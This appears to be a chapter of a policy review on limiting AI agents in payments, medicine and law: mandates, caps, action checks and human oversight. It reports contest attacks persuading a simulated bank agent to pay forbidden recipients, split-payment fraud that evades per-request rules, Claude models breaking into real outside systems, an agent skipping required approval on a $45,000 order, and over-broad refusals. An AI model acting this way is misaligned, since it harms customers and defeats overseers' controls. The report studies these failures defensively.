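The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such mandates. Google launched it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, are now standardising it.

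The protocol relies on two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature lets anyone check which key signed a document and whether the document has been altered since. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It changes if the document changes, so one record can include another's hash to identify the exact version it refers to.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the authority to buy from the authority to pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, meaning the company that holds the customer's card details, such as a digital wallet. Each comes in an open form, which states conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed form, which authorises one particular purchase. If the customer is present, they approve the closed mandates directly.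 If the customer is away, the process runs as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts the two open mandates from what the customer has asked for.
2. A trusted screen shows the terms to the customer, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind this screen may not use a language model. It signs the mandates, which also name the agent's own key so that no other agent can use them.
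3. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a description of the basket and its price.
4. The agent fills in the closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its key.
5. The credential provider checks that the payment meets every condition in the open payment mandate, and issues a token for the purchase. The card network may run the same check.
6. The merchant checks that the agent has approved the exact basket it signed, and that the basket meets every condition in the open checkout mandate.
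7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

Ordinary deterministic code has to carry out all of these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to the agent. The mandate is therefore a structural control, because a persuasive message from the agent cannot make the merchant's software skip a condition.

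AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The open mandates allow one pair of that model, from one named merchant, for at most $200, and they expire an hour after signing. The agent finds the sneakers at $199 and the purchase goes through. At $201, the credential provider would refuse the payment. If the agent put two pairs or a different shoe in the basket, the merchant would refuse the checkout. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also call the customer back to confirm.

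For repeated payments, a customer can allow one payment a month for up to 12 months and set a budget for the total. Whoever enforces the budget must keep a running total, because they cannot tell from a single payment how much the agent has already spent.

The mandates and receipts are linked by their hashes. In a dispute, they can show which terms the customer's side approved, what the merchant offered, that the holder of the agent's key accepted the offer, and that the processor took the payment, but not that the purchase was a good one. The same sneakers may have been on sale elsewhere for $120, and a mandate to pay any invoice below £2,000 would let through a forged invoice for £1,800 without the records showing anything wrong.

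The protocol also has weak points. The shopping agent writes the terms that the customer signs, but the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants. If it confuses a women's size nine with a men's, the customer will sign for the wrong shoe unless they notice the mistake on the screen. In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider signs in place of the customer, so the proof is only as reliable as the provider's own records. AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the roles, so a company that supplies the agent, the trusted screen and the wallet would be partly checking itself.

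The rule against using the same authority twice has a more technical gap. After presenting a mandate, the shopping agent must not present another until it receives a rejection, so the rule depends on compliance by the software the mandate is supposed to control. A careful credential provider would keep its own list of used mandates and refuse a second attempt.

A signed mandate does not settle the legal position either. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) recorded that there is no generally recognised legal framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said that one would have to work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who is liable. A mandate is useful evidence of whether it did, but the specification leaves others to set the rules for resolving disputes and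 for how long to keep the records.

### The FCA's planned framework

AP2 is one of several competing schemes. Mills notes that Mastercard and Visa are piloting agent payments, and that Stripe and OpenAI have developed their own protocol. Alipay, the Chinese payment company, handled 120 million payments initiated by agents in one week of February 2026.

According to Mills, the UK has no definition of agent identity, no requirement to verify an agent and no registry of the companies that operate them. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank therefore cannot distinguish it from an impostor. The schemes that the industry is building to identify agents do not work with one another, and platforms may differ in how they let a customer withdraw an agent's authority.

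Open banking, the UK system through which customers let other companies use their bank data and start payments, already has consents with limits on time and scope. But it requires a person to click "approve", which does not suit an agent that acts days or weeks later. Mills argues that the firm should instead be able to show that each action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped" delegation. In practice, the bank would have to confirm that the customer granted the authority, that it has not expired or been withdrawn, and that it covers the payment. AP2's signatures, expiry times and conditions make most of these checks possible for shopping, but Mills wants a standard that covers many kinds of financial action.

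The FCA has said it will develop a regulatory framework for agentic finance. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported on 19 October that the framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA's Jessica Rusu announced it in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), following Mills's recommendation that the regulator lay the foundations for agentic finance.

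Firms currently have expectations but no standard. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to establish what consents are in place and what an agent may do once they have recognised it. The regulator also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the FCA had called for clear limits on agents and given examples of good and poor practice. A bank deciding this winter whether to accept an agent's payment will still have to choose a private scheme or refuse the payment.

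### What a cap can and cannot limit

Caps are the easiest of these limits to reason about, because they give a figure for the worst case:

maximum loss = largest payment × payments per day × days until somebody stops the agent

If a company caps its agent at £100 a payment and 20 payments a day, and a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the most it can lose is £100 × 20 × 3 = £6,000. This figure is more dependable than an expected loss because it assumes that every payment is wrong, and so requires no estimate of how often the model errs.

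The figure also shows that checking the accounts every evening would help most. If the company finds the fault on the first day, the limit falls to £2,000, and the agent can still do as much useful work.

If the daily count resets at midnight, a fault that lasts three days, from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday, can use four daily allowances, so the company could lose £8,000. The loss stays within £6,000 only if the bank counts payments over any 24-hour period. The £6,000 figure is also for one agent with one set of credentials, and a bank that offered the same agent to many customers would have to multiply it by the number of customers.

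A cap does not stop a payment to the wrong person. The forged invoice for £1,800 exceeds the £100 cap, but an agent that splits large invoices into instalments could pay it in 18 payments of £100, all within one day's allowance. The closed list of supplier accounts would block the first instalment, and a daily cap for each supplier would limit the fraud to whatever that cap allowed. But if the fraudster is already a listed supplier, neither limit prevents the first payment, and the company has to catch the false invoice another way.

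In law and medicine, the same calculation gives the number of people affected rather than the amount of money lost. An agent that may renew 20 prescriptions a day can affect up to 60 patients if a fault lasts three days. A cap does not limit how badly each patient is hurt. Caps are therefore most useful for actions whose harm is financial and modest, while a prescribing agent has to be limited mainly by the list of drugs and the checks on each patient.

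### How limits fail in practice

Even well-chosen limits fail if they do not match what the agent can actually do. The excess permissions that Guda and colleagues found are one example. An approver may read a document that describes an agent for paying suppliers, while the agent's account also allows it to change payroll details. To find the difference, somebody has to list the account's permissions and check which task, if any, requires each one.

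Limits also tend to grow. A supplier complains about a late payment, so the company raises the cap from £100 to £250. Month-end is busy, so it raises the daily limit from 20 payments to 50. Then the person who checked the accounts leaves, and a fault could now last five days instead of three. Each change looks modest, but together they raise the maximum loss from £6,000 to £62,500, more than ten times what somebody originally approved. Closed lists grow too, because people add suppliers when they need them but rarely have a reason to remove one that has stopped trading. The company can guard against this by recalculating the maximum loss at every change and sending any increase above a set figure back to the original approver.

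A boundary that everyone believes is there may also be missing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. A company should therefore test its limits with the agent's own credentials before launch and after every change. It can try to send £101, make a 21st payment in one day, pay an unlisted account and use an expired mandate. The bank should refuse every attempt.

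Such a test covers only the routes that somebody thought to try. Guda and colleagues prove that their audit check works, but the proof assumes that agents can reach outside services only through the software layer that controls their tools. The company paying its suppliers similarly assumes that its agent can pay only with its own credentials. If an old email in the inbox contains the clerk's banking password, an agent that reads the inbox may have a second way to pay, and the caps on its own credentials would not apply.

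## Checking each action before it takes effect

A payment cap applies the same limit to every payment, but many important conditions depend on the particular action. For example, an invoice should match a delivery, a client should have approved a letter, and a patient's last kidney test should have been normal. An organisation can enforce such conditions with an action check, a software test that each proposed action must pass before it takes effect. AP2's comparison of a shopping basket with a signed mandate is an action check for one kind of purchase. Other designs cover payments, trades and prescriptions, and they differ mainly in what information the software can use during the check.

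### From proposal to decision

To renew a prescription, a model sends its tool a request with the patient, the drug and the dose, and ordinary software carries the request out. The action check sits between the two:

1. The agent proposes an action by sending a request.
2. The checking software holds the request and looks up what this agent may do and which rules apply.
3. It collects the facts that the rules mention, such as the date of the last kidney test.
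4. It tests the rules, and then executes the action, refuses it or escalates it. Escalation means handing the case from the agent to a qualified person.
5. It records the request, the facts and the result.

A simple rule for renewing a blood pressure drug might look like this:

```
IF    the drug is not on the approved list
   OR the dose differs from the last prescription
THEN  refuse

ELSE IF  the record has no kidney test from the past 12 months
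      OR the latest result is outside the accepted range
THEN     escalate

ELSE  execute
```

The rule works only if the software applies it to correct facts. If the software takes the test date from the agent's request, a model that invents a date will pass the check. *NOMOS* (2026), a design for agents that handle payments and bookings, therefore relies only on what the tools returned and what the user wrote. A clinic would have to be stricter and take the kidney result from the medical record, because patients can misremember.

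*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) sets out a general specification for such checks, the Open Agent Passport. The "passport" is a signed file that lists an agent's permissions and limits. The software refuses a request if the passport has expired, no rule covers the action, or the checking service is unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. The median decision took 53 milliseconds in a benchmark of 1,000 requests, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the software Uchibeke published in March 2026 could not yet escalate requests. A clinic using it would have had to build that step itself or let the software allow or refuse a renewal when the kidney test was missing.

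After a refusal, the agent usually receives a reason and may try again. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), 11 fixed rules check each entry before an agent writes it. The rules cover, for example, whether the sources it cites exist and belong to the same patient. If an entry fails, the agent gets a short reason code and can correct the entry at most twice. Corrections let an agent fix a wrong reference, but with unlimited attempts, a faulty agent could keep changing its request until some version passed.

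### Rules applied to each request alone

The simplest action check considers only the current request and the agent's permissions, not earlier events. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this design on payments. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to persuade a simulated bank's agent to pay recipients outside its policy. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without the check.

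At the three levels of the contest where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made forbidden transfers in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check in place, there were none in 69,297 runs, and the check still allowed 25,370 payments. Many attacks came from the same people, so Uchibeke does not treat the zero as proof of no risk and gives an upper bound on the risk of 0.38% per contest session.

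The attacks came from real people trying to win money, so they are better evidence than attacks invented by researchers. But Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software, and the result of zero failures follows almost directly from the design. The check compares each recipient with a closed list, and the study counts a failure when money reaches somebody who is not on it. The study is still useful because it shows that persuasion, which sometimes works on a model, has no effect on a comparison in code. Without the check, the models failed only about once in 550 runs, so the benefit per payment is small, although a bank that handles millions of payments would notice it.

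The study does not show that the payments made with the check in place were justified. The policy allowed documented transfers to one approved recipient, and the study did not assess whether each one was legitimate. At one level, the attacks led the models to request a payment in 79.4% of runs without the check, almost always to that recipient.

In an earlier result from the same contest, all 879 attempts against the strictest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, failed. This result is weaker than it sounds because the policy at that level gave the agent no power to make payments.

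### Rules that take earlier actions into account

Some actions are wrong only because of what came before them. An airline may require its agent to describe a change to a booking and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. *Concordat* (2026) describes a customer who tells the agent to stop asking and get on with it, which a model may treat as permission. The booking often ends up as the customer wanted, so a widely used benchmark scored most such conversations as successes. If a law firm's regulator requires the client to approve every letter, skipping that approval would be a breach even if the letter were perfect.

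The software needs a record of earlier events to enforce such a rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes software that records messages, tool calls and results, and how each led to the next. A rule can then require that a request's history include an approval.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at Google, took this approach further. If a user types "Pay my Acme invoice", Sapien's rules require the agent to read the invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay the amount on the invoice. A language model writes these rules for each task before the agent starts. It receives only the user's instruction and the documentation for the tools, so a malicious email cannot influence it. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, keeping track of which step the agent has reached and what the earlier tools returned.

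Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has short tasks in synthetic workplaces, including a bank. Toolathlon has longer tasks in a realistic setting with 32 software applications, and the team invented the attackers' goals for this benchmark. They assumed that an attacker already had complete control of the agent, and checked whether the rules still allowed any series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

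| Share of attacks ruled out | AgentDojo (949 attacks) | Toolathlon (212 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools only | 83–87% | 32% |
| Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |

The ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures come from one model. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without any rules.

About a third of the Toolathlon attacks remained possible because their goals needed the same tools and data as the user's task. The model that writes the rules can also get them wrong because it cannot see the data in advance. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury", so the agent could not make a legitimate booking. Sapien is meant for general assistants whose next task nobody can predict. A company whose agent only pays suppliers could have people write the rules once and test them on last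 year's invoices.

### Proof from an outside authority

Memory does not help when the deciding fact lies outside the agent's own systems, such as whether a prescriber's licence is still valid. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the agent have no power to carry out high-risk actions and instead have to collect evidence from independent services.

To prescribe a controlled drug, such as an opioid, the agent first declares what it intends to do. A central hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent then asks three services to confirm the patient's record, the absence of dangerous drug interactions, and the prescriber's registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal agency that controls such drugs. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can neither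 forge a clearance nor reuse one from another patient. The hub checks the signatures and applies a rule that, in plain logic, requires all of the following:

- the interaction service has cleared the drug;
- the registration is valid;
- the patient is at least 18;
- if the drug is a controlled substance, the registration covers its category;
- if the patient has transferred from another provider, the hub has a receipt showing that the medical records were released.

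Salfeld-Nebgen built a working demonstration but reports no evaluation, even on synthetic data. The case for the design therefore rests on its logic, which is strong on one point. A model that wrongly treats the interaction check as done still cannot prescribe, because it lacks the required signature.

The signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. An interaction service with an incomplete list of medicines can clear a dangerous combination. Similarly, the registration check confirms that a registration is valid, but not that its holder has looked at the case. Facts can also change between the check and the prescription, and a short expiry time reduces that risk without removing it. Collecting several signatures for every action takes time and engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the method for high-stakes actions and doubts that it suits routine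 ones.

### Authorisation tied to one transaction

Markets move quickly, so an approval can become wrong within minutes. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE-Fin, a system for financial agents that ties each authorisation to one exact order, message or policy and checks it again at the moment of use. An agent that has reserved money for a trade still needs a separate authorisation to place it. That authorisation names the exact order and the conditions under which it may go ahead, such as a recent price. The software rejects the order if the price is out of date when the order goes out, or if the order has changed by even one share.

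The team wrote 616 synthetic test cases, most of them generated by combining conditions such as fresh or old data and small or large positions. Under their full rules, 587 of these should have been refused. A fixed checklist approved 294 of the 587. A version of SAGE-Fin that checked authorisations only when issuing them approved 61, and the full version approved none. The full version's result was certain in advance because its own rules defined the right answers. The 61 approvals are more informative because they show that checking only at the time of issue leaves gaps, though they don't measure how often those gaps would matter in real trading.

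Part of SAGE-Fin, which checks messages to customers, later ran at an unnamed digital-asset platform. A separate operational team reviewed it favourably, but Tang and colleagues publish no figures on its effect. They acknowledge that the prototype cannot stop an agent from using the same authorisation twice for the same order. If the market is slow to respond and the agent tries again, the customer could buy the same shares twice.

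Guda and colleagues' system for checking the identity of credit applicants links every tool call to a customer's case, instead of a single order, by including the case number. Before each call, the software checks whether the agent may use that tool, whether personal data has been removed and whether the policy it relies on is approved and in force. If the evidence for a case is incomplete at the end, the system sends the case to a person and issues no decision.

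Guda and colleagues' main figures come from real applicants, unlike the SAGE-Fin test cases. The system settled about four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers. The median had previously been two to three days. These figures measure speed, and they give no error rate. Their mathematical proof covers only whether the record of a case meets their control rules, and they point out that a complete record can still contain a wrong decision.

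### A harmful sequence of permitted steps

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives an example of a fraud in which every step is permitted. A company requires a second approval for transfers of $5,000 or more. An attacker gets the agent to send $4,800 to the same account five times in half an hour. None of the transfers needs a second approval, and the company loses $24,000.

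| Design | Does it stop the transfers? |
|---|---|
| Rules applied to each request alone | No, because each transfer is below $5,000 |
| Rules that take earlier actions into account | Yes, if a rule adds up the transfers to each account |
| Proof from an outside authority | Only if one of the authorities certifies the running total |
| Authorisation tied to one transaction | Only if its conditions include the running total |

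Uchibeke concedes this weakness in the Open Agent Passport and has drafted a version that keeps running totals. A daily cap would not necessarily help, because the example passport in the specification allows $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day, and the five transfers fit within both limits. Salfeld-Nebgen also accepts that an agent can pursue a harmful goal through steps that each have valid evidence.

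The exact wording of a history rule determines how much money is lost before the rule stops a transfer. If the software refuses any transfer that would bring the day's total for one account to $5,000 or more without a second approval, it stops the second transfer and the company loses $4,800. Marín and Chaudhary's rule is triggered by three or more transfers that are each below the threshold but together reach it. If the software checked this rule one transfer at a time, it would stop only the third transfer, after the company had lost $9,600. They instead apply the rule to the agent's whole plan before the first step, which avoids that loss but requires the agent to declare a plan and keep to it. They worked out their example on paper and have not yet tested the system in practice.

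*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) tested a simulated budget with a limit of 500 and found that a formal check on the cumulative total enforced the limit against split payments, while language models acting as judges gave unstable results. Even a reliable total protects only against the patterns its designers thought to count. An attacker who spread transfers across five accounts would pass a rule that counts them per account. In medicine, an agent that may issue 30 days' supply at a time could renew a drug every 20 days, leaving the patient with 60 days' worth of spare tablets after four months, unless a rule also limited the total supply.

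A sequence of actions can cause harm even without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that escalates any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. The software finds four exceptions, but three steps then remove one each. One step matches two addresses to the same property, another deletes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in the floor area as too small to matter. The final check correctly counts one remaining exception and lets the application through.

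A running total would not help here, because the earlier steps have changed the number the software counts. Kurady and colleagues would have the software recount from the original documents. They also distinguish correcting an error, such as deleting a duplicate record, from making a judgement, such as deciding that a discrepancy is immaterial. Software can reliably count four exceptions, but an underwriter should decide whether the fourth one matters.

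### Duties that do not fit into rules

The same difficulty affects many professional duties. A financial adviser may have to act in the client's best interests, a doctor has to take reasonable care, and a lawyer must be candid with the court. These open standards state an aim and leave the professional to work out what it requires in each case. Software can enforce only conditions that someone has written in a form it can test.

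A share purchase can match the customer's risk profile and stay below every cap, and still be wrong for someone who needs the money for a house deposit in March. The renewal rule above would approve a renewal for a patient whose kidney test is normal but who has written to the clinic about fainting. A court claim can have every field filled in and still omit the customer's letter complaining about the goods. Candour is especially hard to check because the software examines what the agent proposes to file, and the breach may be something the agent left out.

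Part of each standard can still be written as rules. A firm cannot test for "best interests", but it can require a risk questionnaire from the past year, a minimum amount left in cash and fees below a set level. These rules prevent some bad purchases and take very little effort to apply to each transaction. Writing them and keeping them correct takes more work. *NOMOS* argues that hand-written checks move the bottleneck from the model to the person who maintains the rules.

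Guda and colleagues describe a lender whose agent enforced an outdated policy because nobody had signed off the new version. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept requiring it until an internal audit found the problem. Rules can also shut people out. The process required two contact channels, such as a phone number and an email address, so the roughly one in nine applicants with only one working channel could not complete it, however creditworthy they were.

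A rule that is too broad can instead block harmless requests. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system whose safety check at first compared drugs with the patient's condition only when the system wrote a clinical document. Extending the check to every task lowered the system's score on a sample of 50 by 13.8 percentage points, because the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. The developers then narrowed the check to output that tells somebody what to take or do.

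Escalating cases that the rules cannot settle keeps professional judgement in the process, but uses up the time that the agent was supposed to save. In Guda and colleagues' system, the one case in five that went to a reviewer took up to a week. The lender handled roughly 100 cases a day before it had agents. At that volume, about 20 a day would need review, and the number would grow with the business. Reviewers also miss errors, and the software can escalate only the problems it detects. It can detect a missing kidney test, but the message about fainting will reach a doctor only if part of the system identifies it as important.

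A second language model could do that reading. Tiffany and colleagues let their rules put a narrow yes-or-no question to a model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and show it only the two texts. A "yes" cannot permit anything the other rules forbid, so if an attacker fools the model, the user is no worse off than with the other rules alone. The radiology project similarly runs its model checker only on actions that have passed the 11 fixed rules, and the software blocks the action if the checker breaks down. A clinic could likewise ask a model whether the patient's messages mention a new symptom, and escalate every "yes".

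A model that judges actions also relies on trained behaviour and makes its own errors. Uchibeke had two models read the contest transcripts and decide whether each attack had succeeded. One recognised 99.1% of the confirmed successes and the other only 64.4%, although the payment log already contained the answer. Judging whether an investment serves someone's best interests is harder, and no log contains the answer. Each wrong refusal also delays a legitimate action or gives a person another case to review. A firm should therefore test a judge on the firm's past cases before relying on it, and use it only to add refusals and escalations.

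The remaining option is to have the agent itself reason about the rules and their purpose. A developer can train a model to do this, but may have to retrain it when the policy changes. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) instead instructed an agent in a supermarket supply chain to review the relevant rules before each action, explain whether the action complied, and then proceed, correct itself or escalate. This added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs across four scenarios, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

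Bandara and colleagues argue that such an agent can apply a rule's purpose to situations its author never foresaw. That ability would matter most for open standards, but their tests barely examine it. In their main example, an agent declined to contact a supplier outside the verified register, but a written rule already forbade such contact. In both of the failed runs, the agent found the right rules and recognised the conflict, then reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. One of those runs involved a $45,000 order, and the rules required a person's approval above $10,000. A single line of code comparing the two numbers would have caught the error, and Bandara and colleagues recommend adding fixed checks wherever an organisation needs certainty.

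## Human approval and how many errors it catches

The agent that mishandled a $45,000 order in Bandara and colleagues' tests should have asked a person first. Software can enforce that step by holding the order until somebody with the right login approves it, but it cannot make that person read the order. The value of human approval as a structural control therefore depends on how well people spot mistakes in work a machine has already finished.

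### Four forms of oversight

The strictest form of human approval requires a person to approve every action separately, as Garfield.Law's clients do for each step of a debt claim. This gives the person a chance to stop any error before it takes effect, but the agent has to wait each time and ends up working much like an assistive tool.

An organisation can instead let the agent handle ordinary cases and ask a person to approve only those that the software escalates, such as a prescription renewal for a patient with no recent kidney test. Reviewers then have more time for each case, and they have a reason to be suspicious because something already looks wrong. But they never see harmful cases with no obvious warning signs, such as a false invoice from a listed supplier for a plausible amount, because the software doesn't escalate them.

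Retrospective review checks all or a sample of an agent's actions after they happen. It does not delay the agent, and it can reveal a fault that would otherwise continue for months. It limits the harm only to the extent that people can still undo the action. A company can ask a supplier to return a duplicate payment, but a clinic that reviews its prescription renewals every Friday may discover that a patient has been taking the wrong tablets since Monday.

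In the loosest form of human oversight, supervision with power to intervene, a person watches the agent's activity and can interrupt it but does not decide on individual actions. This works best for faults that appear as a pattern, such as a burst of payments to one account. It works poorly for finding single errors. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the supervisor has about three seconds to check each one.

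### What the EU and FINRA ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it in a particular case. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the power to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, among the article's key requirements.

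The article does not require a person to approve every action or set a share of errors that overseers must catch. The European Union postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly.

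An agent that pays a company's suppliers or files its debt claims would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Where the article does apply, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises it for concentrating on providers. Providers have to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias also comes from the system's design and the conditions of its use, and the analysis finds that the Act does not adequately address these causes. An overseer who has read a warning about automation bias will probably still trust the system too much when they have 100 cases to approve in a morning.

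FINRA asks for less in its 2026 oversight report. It invites brokerages to consider where to put "human in the loop" oversight of agents, and notes that an agent may need supervisory processes specific to its type and scope. For generative AI in general, it suggests that people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. Each brokerage still has to decide which trades a person must approve and how closely that person should check them.

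### Experiments with planted errors

An organisation's records rarely show how many errors its reviewers miss, because nobody knows about the missed ones. Researchers therefore plant errors in AI output and observe how reviewers respond.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

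The physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the whole drop came from the other three cases, the physicians diagnosed about 62% of those correctly.

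These figures measure diagnosis, and a physician could have rejected the wrong advice and still reached a wrong answer. *EduPanel* (2026), a study from education, measured detection directly. Experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 55% of the errors four points off the right score, but only 29% of those two points off. Judging a lesson is more subjective than comparing an invoice with a purchase order, so a clerk checking invoices would probably catch more than 44% of errors. But small errors matter in payments and doses too, and a reviewer is likely to find them harder to see than large ones.

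Experience helps people catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

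| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and radiologists might trust a real product more or less than they trusted this supposed AI advice. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group gave a wrong rating more than half the time, though such readers usually rated those images correctly.

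Similar lapses occur in hospital work. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which an AI tool drafted summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Resident doctors, who are still in training, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians. Senior doctors then reviewed the summaries and flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. This is mildly encouraging, because the second reader found errors that the first had left in. But two readers who trust the same polished prose may also miss the same errors, so a second review may not halve the number that remain.

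AI systems can leave reviewers many errors to catch. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes of consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Some had wrong information about allergies or medicines, and some recorded a physical examination when the consultation was by telephone. The audit did not test how many of these failures clinicians would have corrected, although their signature on every note is the safeguard usually cited.

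In the audit, two AI models checked a sample of notes, and the share they counted as flawed ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the definition of an error. A clinic that tells its reviewers only to "look for mistakes" will therefore get detection rates that it cannot compare between reviewers.

All of these studies concern medicine or education, so their figures may not apply to a clerk who approves payments. They may also overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in practice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set in Pakistan were wrong, whereas a useful agent is wrong far less often, and people check less carefully when errors are rare.

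### Fading skill and attention

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, originated the argument that automation erodes the skill needed to supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that operators keep their skill by running a process by hand, and get less practice once a machine does the routine work. Yet designers still rely on them to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest. Bainbridge added that automation leaves people to watch for rare events over long periods, which they do badly.

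Both problems could affect a clinic that uses an agent to renew prescriptions. A physician who has renewed blood pressure drugs for 20 years can sense which requests look odd, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's renewals may never develop that sense. The loss would take years to appear, so it would not show up in a pilot that lasts a few months and uses reviewers who learned the work before the agent arrived.

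Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when an agent makes fewer errors. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer handles 240 a day. The reviewer would see an error about once every four working days, and approving every action without reading it would still be right 99.9% of the time. For the same reason, a high rate of agreement between physicians and an AI system, such as that reported in Utah's renewal pilot, is weak evidence that the physicians would catch a bad renewal.

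### Signed court filings

The courts provide a rough natural test of whether personal responsibility makes people check what they sign. A lawyer who signs a filing answers for its contents, and a judge can fine or suspend one who cites a case that does not exist. Checking that a case exists is also easy, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Lawyers have had plenty of warning since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two of them for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

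False citations have continued nonetheless. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

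In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides filed briefs with invented citations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that, on each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI without verifying the result, and a local lawyer signed the brief without reviewing it or knowing about the AI. The court discovered the problem when it could not find the cases. On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers. She fined the two who had used AI $2,500 and $3,500, banned them from the district for two years, and ordered the local lawyers to pay $1,000 each. Aycock wrote that the duty to verify "cannot be outsourced to technology" (Legal Cheek, 2026).

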